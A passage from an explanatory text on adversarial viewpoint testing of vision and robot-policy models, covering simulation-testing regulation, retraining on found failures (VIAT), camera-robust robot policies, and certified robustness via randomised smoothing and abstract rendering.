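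*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* amended the rules in March 2026. It added detailed requirements for automated parking but left the section on simulation unchanged. The UN regulation on driver-assistance systems has its own annex on the credibility of simulation tools.

The UN has since extended this approach to driverless vehicles in general. On 24 June 2026, its World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted international rules for them, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). UN News (2026) reports that virtual testing tools have to meet strict credibility criteria. The rules consist of two parallel texts, a UN Regulation and a Global Technical Regulation. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a summary of the second, says that manufacturers have to combine simulation with track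 tests and tests in real conditions, present a documented argument that the vehicle is safe, and monitor it after it goes into use. GlobalAutoRegs also summarises a late amendment, included in the text put to the vote, that requires manufacturers to document the scope and limitations of each set of simulation tools.

A simulator's inaccuracy under some conditions affects adversarial search more than ordinary testing, because a search tends to move towards unusual combinations of settings, where the developers are least likely to have compared the simulator with reality. A tester can keep the search within the validated range but miss failures outside it, or search beyond that range and treat each result as a candidate for a physical test.

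## Training on the failures found, and proving their absence

An obvious way to fix the failures a search finds is to add those scenes to the model's training data. Alcorn and colleagues tried this with their adversarial poses. The retrained network recognised its training objects in almost any pose, but still failed on most poses of other objects from the same categories.

### Retraining on thirty objects

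The researchers added 30 categories to ImageNet's 1,000, one for each of their 3D models, and trained an AlexNet on the enlarged collection. Each new category held 1,350 renders of a single object in poses that Inception-v3 had mislabelled with high confidence. They used 1,300 for training and 50 for validation. They then drew a million random poses of each object and of each of seven new 3D models whose categories were already among the 30.

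| Objects | Median error before retraining | Median error after |
|---|---|---|
| 30 objects used in training | 99.67% | 6.7% |
| 7 held-out objects | 99.81% | 89.2% |

Even the small improvement on held-out objects may have little to do with shape. All the added renders had the same plain grey background, which the network could have used to tell them from ordinary photographs. A network that did this and then guessed at random among the 30 new categories would be wrong 96.7% of the time, not much more often than the retrained AlexNet.

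The training renders included only one bus, so the network could identify it by its paintwork instead of learning what buses have in common when seen from below or behind. Alcorn and colleagues suspected that many more objects would help, but they couldn't test this because no large public collection of sufficiently realistic 3D models existed at the time.

They also searched only once, against a different network. The 6.7% is an average over random poses, so a search for the retrained network's own failures would still succeed on a typical training object.

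### Searching and training in turn

Viewpoint-invariant adversarial training (VIAT), by Ruan and colleagues, uses more objects and repeats the search as the classifier changes. It tries to solve

min over W of Σ_i max over p_i of { E[L(f_W(R(v)), y_i)] + λ H(p_i) }.

W stands for the classifier's weights, and p_i is a distribution of camera views v of object i. The inner maximisation is the GMVFool attack, which searches for several regions of bad views. The outer minimisation adjusts the weights to lower the loss on views from those regions. VIAT alternates between the two steps because a classifier trained on one fixed set of bad views could learn those views and keep its other weaknesses.

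The training set, IM3D, consists of the 1,000 synthetic objects that also appear in ImageNet-V+. In each of the 100 categories, nine objects are for training and one is for testing. The procedure is:

1. Fit a fast NeRF to each object.
2. Search for bad views of all 900 training objects, using a mixture of 15 bell curves for each.
3. Draw views from these mixtures, render them and mix them with ordinary photographs, at one render for every 32 photographs.
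4. Update the classifier.
5. Pick one object per category at random, search again for its bad views, and return to step 3.

The fifth step saves a lot of time. Ruan and colleagues report in the extended version of the paper that a search takes about three minutes per object on one graphics card. Repeating it for all 900 objects would therefore take about 45 hours in each of the 60 rounds of training.

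The regions of bad views also tended to shrink as training went on, so the classifier saw less variety. To counter this, VIAT draws half of its views from the distribution found for another object in the same category, since bad views tend to be similar within a category.

The table gives accuracy on ordinary photographs and on adversarial views of the 100 held-out objects, found by GMVFool.

| Training | ResNet-50, photographs | ResNet-50, adversarial views | ViT-B/16, photographs | ViT-B/16, adversarial views |
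|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 85.60% | 8.98% | 92.88% | 29.10% |
| Plus renders from common views | 85.76% | 19.30% | 92.78% | 46.48% |
| Plus renders from random views | 85.82% | 33.52% | 92.78% | 67.34% |
| VIAT with ViewFool | 85.66% | 58.75% | 92.70% | 82.03% |
| VIAT with GMVFool | 85.70% | 59.61% | 92.56% | 83.13% |

VIAT barely reduced ordinary accuracy. It raised ResNet-50's accuracy on adversarial views by 51 percentage points, though training on random views alone gave about half of that gain. For ViT-B/16, random views gave more than two-thirds of the gain. The choice of search method made little difference on this test. A one-point gap between the two versions of VIAT could easily be chance with only 100 held-out objects.

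These gains on unseen objects are far larger than the gain in Alcorn's study. A likely reason is that VIAT had nine objects per category instead of one, but it also used better networks and a narrower range of views, mostly from above and at close range. Neither study varied the number of objects while keeping everything else fixed, so we don't know how many are enough.

#### Smaller gains on real photographs

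Ruan and colleagues also tested the retrained ResNet-50 on real images from Objectron and CO3D. Objectron consists of videos filmed around everyday objects, and CO3D also shows objects from many angles.

| Test images | Photographs only | VIAT |
|---|---|---|
| ObjectNet | 35.92% | 37.39% |
| CO3D | 64.68% | 66.04% |
| Objectron, chairs | 38.82% | 39.75% |
| Objectron, computers | 60.19% | 63.40% |
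| Objectron, cameras | 81.42% | 86.93% |

Most of the gains are between one and three points. I'd expect smaller gains on these images because they aren't adversarial views, but ObjectNet includes many objects in odd positions, and accuracy on it was low enough to leave much room to improve. The classifier may have learned to recognise unusual views mainly in synthetic renders, which would be another effect of the simulation-to-reality gap.

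VIAT's most impressive result was raising ViT-B/16's score on ImageNet-V+ from 11.80% to 75.49%. But unless the researchers removed the training objects from that benchmark, the classifier had already been trained on nine-tenths of the test objects.

#### Vision-language models

Models trained on images and text have the same weakness. In tests by Ruan and colleagues, BLIP-2 with its largest image encoder labelled 83.76% of ordinary views of the synthetic objects correctly, but only 57.92% of the images in ImageNet-V+. CLIP ViT-B/16 fell from 66.60% to 37.99%. The ImageNet-V+ views, like those in ImageNet-V, came from an attack on a different network, so these aren't worst-case scores.

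*Omniview-Tuning* (2024) addresses the weakness with far more data, using over four million image-caption pairs that show more than 100,000 objects from several viewpoints. It trains the model to represent different views of an object similarly, concentrating on the views that differ most from the rest. It changes only a small part of the model, which reduces the computation needed and makes the model less likely to lose its existing abilities.

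### Diagnosing a failure before retraining

A failed simulation run doesn't show which of its conditions caused the failure. If an aircraft leaves the runway on a cloudy evening, the cause could be the clouds, the low sun or the aircraft's starting position. Adding images of cloudy evenings to the training data may help, but a tester who knows the cause can choose more useful images.

*Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System with VerifAI* (2020) describes diagnosing a network's failures before retraining it. The experimental system, from Boeing, uses a neural network to follow the centreline of a runway. VerifAI searched a flight simulator for conditions that made the system fail, and found runs in which the aircraft strayed far from the line or left the runway. The researchers sorted the failures into kinds and confirmed their causes with targeted tests.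 They then retrained the network on images chosen using these results. This removed several kinds of failure and improved the aircraft's overall performance, which the researchers judged by how well it followed the line and not just by the network's error on individual images.

### Three repairs for robot policies

Three methods from 2026 try to make robot policies less sensitive to camera position. One changes the policy's input images, another changes the form of its output, and the third changes its training loss.

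#### Redrawing the view from the old camera position

AnyCamVLA, by Heo and colleagues, leaves the policy unchanged. A second network redraws the moved camera's images to show the scene from the camera position used in training. It produces about 27 images a second, while the policy needs about ten.

With the main camera in LIBERO's simulated tasks moved by up to 15 cm and 60°, the policy π0.5 succeeded in 69.9% of tasks without help and 94.5% with redrawn images. Retraining π0.5 on demonstrations rendered from many camera positions gave 87.2%. Retraining on demonstrations of only one task made the policy worse at the other nine tasks in the group from new viewpoints. The policy also gradually lost some of its ability from the original viewpoint, even when retrained on all ten tasks.

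On LIBERO's long tasks, the redrawing network helped only after further training on simulated scenes. When trained only on real indoor videos, it lowered success from 49.0% to 33.2%. The further training, which used pictures but no robot demonstrations, raised success to 88.6%.

AnyCamVLA also requires the exact camera positions, both in training and in use. In the main tests only one of the robot's two cameras had moved, so the network still had one familiar view. Heo and colleagues say that it can fail with a single camera far from the original position, or when something hides a large part of the scene. In those cases the network has to generate the parts of the scene that the camera can't see, and the policy acts on an image that may be wrong there.

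#### Letting the policy work out where the camera is

*From Fixed to Free Cameras* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) introduces CamVLA, a method that does not need known camera positions. Most policies take an image and output a movement in the robot's coordinates, so the right output for "move towards the left of the picture" depends on where the camera is. CamVLA outputs the movement in the camera's coordinates and separately estimates how the camera is rotated relative to the robot.

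If R is the camera's rotation and τ its position, a point p_c in camera coordinates is at

p_b = R p_c + τ

in the robot's coordinates. A movement is the difference between two points, so τ cancels:

Δp_b = R Δp_c.

Therefore, only errors in the estimated rotation can send the arm in the wrong direction. If the rotation is off by 9°, a 10 cm movement misses its target by up to 1.6 cm, and the policy can correct some of that error at its next step.

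In simulation, Li and colleagues trained on 13 camera angles spaced 15° apart and tested on the angles between them. CamVLA raised the success rate of the policy π0 from 33.2% to 51.4%. On a real robot, they trained with five cameras and then moved three of them around the robot.

| Policy | Camera not moved | Moved 5° | Moved 10° | Moved 15° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 63.3% | 53.3% | 39.3% | 16.0% |
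| π0 with CamVLA | 79.0% | 68.0% | 55.3% | 29.3% |
| GR00T N1.7 | 64.7% | 52.0% | 35.7% | 14.7% |
| GR00T N1.7 with CamVLA | 80.7% | 72.3% | 53.0% | 33.0% |

CamVLA leads π0 by about as much with the camera in its original place as after a 15° move. The method seems to help the policy learn from several cameras at once, but performance still falls steeply when the camera moves. Errors in the estimated camera angle explain only part of this decline. When trained in simulation on angles 45° apart, CamVLA succeeded 21.2% of the time, and giving it the true camera position raised this only to 26.3%.

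#### Penalising disagreement between two views

A third approach leaves the policy's inputs and outputs unchanged. Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies*, show the policy two images of the same moment from different cameras. The correct action is the same for both, so they add a penalty to the training loss whenever the two predicted actions differ.

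Suppose the demonstrated movement is 5 cm, and the policy predicts 4 cm from one camera and 6 cm from the other. The average squared error is 1, the same as if the policy predicted 6 cm from both, so ordinary training does not distinguish between the two cases. Adding the penalty, λ times the squared difference between the predictions, raises the loss to 1 + 4λ in the first case and leaves it at 1 in the second. Training then puts more weight on errors that depend on the camera. The actual method applies the penalty to the intermediate steps by which the policy turns random noise into an action.

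The researchers rendered 338,575 pairs of images from LIBERO demonstrations and tested the policies on the camera changes in LIBERO-Plus. They blacked out the wrist camera throughout, so the policies couldn't rely on a view that hadn't changed.

| Training of π0.5 | Original camera | Changed camera |
|---|---|---|
| Original camera only | 91.1% | 16.8% |
| Image pairs, no penalty | 93.6% | 79.8% |
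| Image pairs, with penalty | 94.2% | 87.2% |
| Penalty applied to mismatched pairs | 50.8% | 25.8% |

Most of the improvement comes from training on more camera positions, and the penalty adds another seven points. In the last row, the penalty compared predictions for different moments, which pushed the policy towards the same action for every input. The resulting collapse shows that the penalty helps by matching predictions across views of the same moment, not by smoothing predictions in general.

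The training pairs came from the same kinds of camera change as the tests. But when Huang and colleagues left part of the range of camera changes out of training, the penalty still helped there, most clearly when the camera moved around the scene. On a real robot with a camera position not used in training, the success rate rose from 53.3% to 74.4%.

#### Choosing between them

The success rates of the three methods aren't comparable, because the researchers used different tasks, camera changes and baselines. AnyCamVLA is the most practical when the camera positions are known and retraining the policy would be expensive. The consistency penalty suits a team that can retrain the policy and record or render the same moment from two cameras. CamVLA needs neither known positions nor paired images when in use, but two-thirds of its attempts on a real robot still failed after a 15° camera move.

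None of the three studies searched for the worst camera position, so their results are averages over sampled or fixed positions.

Each repair also teaches a policy to ignore something, which is only safe if the task never depends on it. Camera position is usually safe to ignore, because the correct arm movement rarely depends on it. Lighting is harder, because a policy trained to act the same under white and orange lamps may have to disregard some differences in colour, and could then confuse a white cup with an orange one. Anyone who trains a policy to withstand lighting changes should also test it on tasks that require telling colours apart.

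### A guarantee from random samples

Randomised smoothing can prove that no bad view remains within a limited range, but it replaces the classifier with a slower one. The new classifier adds random noise to the camera settings many times, renders each version, runs the original classifier on every image and returns the most common label.

Let v be the camera setting, and let the noise follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Suppose the original classifier gives the correct label on a share p of the noisy versions, with p above one half. The argument for how far the camera can move runs as follows:

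1. Call the settings at which the original classifier is right "good". A random draw around v lands on a good setting with probability p.
2. Move the centre of the draws by a distance r. Draws now land more often ahead of v and less often behind it.
3. For a given p, the worst arrangement therefore has every good setting behind some cut-off and every bad one beyond it.
4. A share p of the original draws fell short of the cut-off, so the cut-off lies σ z(p) ahead of v. Here z(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a share p of a bell curve lies.
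5. After the move, the cut-off is only σ z(p) − r ahead of the centre. While that is positive, more than half of the draws are still good, and the correct label still wins.

The label therefore can't change within a radius of

r = σ z(p).

Suppose only yaw varies and σ is 10°. If 90% of the noisy versions get the correct label, z(0.9) = 1.28 and the guarantee covers 12.8° either way. At 99%, it covers 23.3°. If only half are correct, the radius is zero. Larger noise can extend the guarantee, but it usually also lowers p.

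The argument assumes nothing about how the classifier or renderer works, so it applies to networks of any size. But it requires the value of p, which a tester can only estimate from a finite number of renders. Testers usually use a cautious lower bound for p, which leaves a small chance that the guarantee is wrong.

#### Certified viewpoints

ViewRS, by Ruan and colleagues, applies randomised smoothing to the camera settings of objects stored as NeRFs. For each object, they started from a natural view and rendered 1,000 noisy versions, allowing a 0.1% chance of error. They measured all six camera settings as fractions of half their permitted range and used noise of σ = 0.1 on that scale. Yaw could vary by 180° either way, so a radius of 0.1 corresponds to 18° of yaw. The last column gives the average radius in degrees of yaw.

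| Classifier | Certified accuracy before and after VIAT | Average radius before and after VIAT | Radius after VIAT, if only yaw changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 41%, 77% | 0.105, 0.150 | 27° |
| ViT-B/16 | 78%, 94% | 0.167, 0.201 | 36° |
| Swin-B | 85%, 90% | 0.184, 0.193 | 35° |

For a radius of 0.1, Ruan and colleagues list changes of 18°, 7° and 3° in the three angles, and shifts of about 1% to 2.5% of the camera's distance. The guarantee covers any one of these changes alone, but not all of them at once, because the radius limits their combined size. If all six settings change by equal fractions of their ranges, yaw can change by only about 7°, rather than 18°.

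The procedure also limits the radius that can be certified. Even if all 1,000 renders get the correct label, the cautious lower limit for p is about 99.3%, which gives a radius of 0.246, or 44° of yaw. A certificate centred on the front of an object therefore can't extend to its back, however good the classifier is. Covering the whole circle would require several overlapping certificates, each with a classifier that is reliable around its centre.

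A more serious limitation is that the smoothed classifier needs about a thousand views of an object to label it once. A car's camera supplies one view, and the car has no NeRF of an object it has just encountered. ViewRS is therefore more useful for comparing classifiers on known objects than for running on a car. Its proof also assumes that the NeRF's images are correct, so it doesn't cover a real camera's images if the NeRF is wrong.

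*Robustness Certification of Visual Perception Models via Camera Motion Smoothing* (2022) applies the same idea to a camera moving in a room. It renders the shifted views from a dense coloured point cloud of the whole room. For movements of up to 10 cm forwards or backwards, it reports a certified accuracy of 81.7%. The proof depends on the point cloud being accurate and dense enough to show what the moved camera would see, so it doesn't cover a person who walks in after the recording.

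### Bounding every image in a range of poses

A tester can also try to prove that the original classifier, without added noise, keeps the same label across a range of poses. This method calculates limits that contain every image the renderer could produce in that range, rather than sampling poses, and then checks whether any image within those limits could change the label.

In the earlier example of a pixel partly covered by a bus, the pixel's brightness was 0.1 + 0.8e when the edge of the bus was at position e. If the yaw is uncertain and the edge can lie anywhere from 0.3 to 0.5, the brightness must be between 0.34 and 0.50. The same calculation gives the darkest and brightest possible values for every pixel. A verification program then carries these limits through the network's layers. If the lowest possible score for "bus" is above the highest possible score for every other label, no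 pose in the range can fool the classifier.

Separate limits for each pixel allow images that no pose could produce. Suppose a bus slides to the right by s, where s is between 0 and 0.2. A pixel on its left edge has brightness 0.9 − 0.8s and one on its right edge has 0.1 + 0.8s, so the two always sum to 1. But the separate limits are 0.74 to 0.90 and 0.10 to 0.26, which allow any sum from 0.84 to 1.16. The upper end corresponds to a bus that has grown wider. If the classifier would mislabel such a bus, the proof fails even if the classifier labels every real pose correctly.

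Verification programs reduce this problem by keeping each pixel as a formula in s for as long as possible, so that the two changes cancel. They can also divide a wide range of poses into narrow ranges and verify each separately. Like a grid search, this division becomes impractical when all six pose numbers vary.

*Abstract Rendering* (2025) applies this approach to scenes stored as NeRFs or Gaussian splats. For splats, one obstacle is that the front-to-back order of the blobs can change as the camera moves. The method replaces steps like this sorting with simpler upper and lower limits that hold for every pose in the range. It can handle scenes with up to a million blobs, and the paper uses the resulting limits to verify a classifier, an object detector and a network that estimates position.

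This proof requires the renderer's exact formulas, whereas smoothing needs only its images. But the proof covers the classifier that a system would actually run, and its result doesn't depend on random sampling. If the proof fails, the tester can't tell whether a bad pose exists or the limits were too loose, and has to narrow the range or search for an actual failure.

Both kinds of proof apply only to particular scenes and to the settings the tester chose to vary. A certificate for one reconstructed bus over 20° of yaw doesn't cover a different bus, or the same bus in fog.
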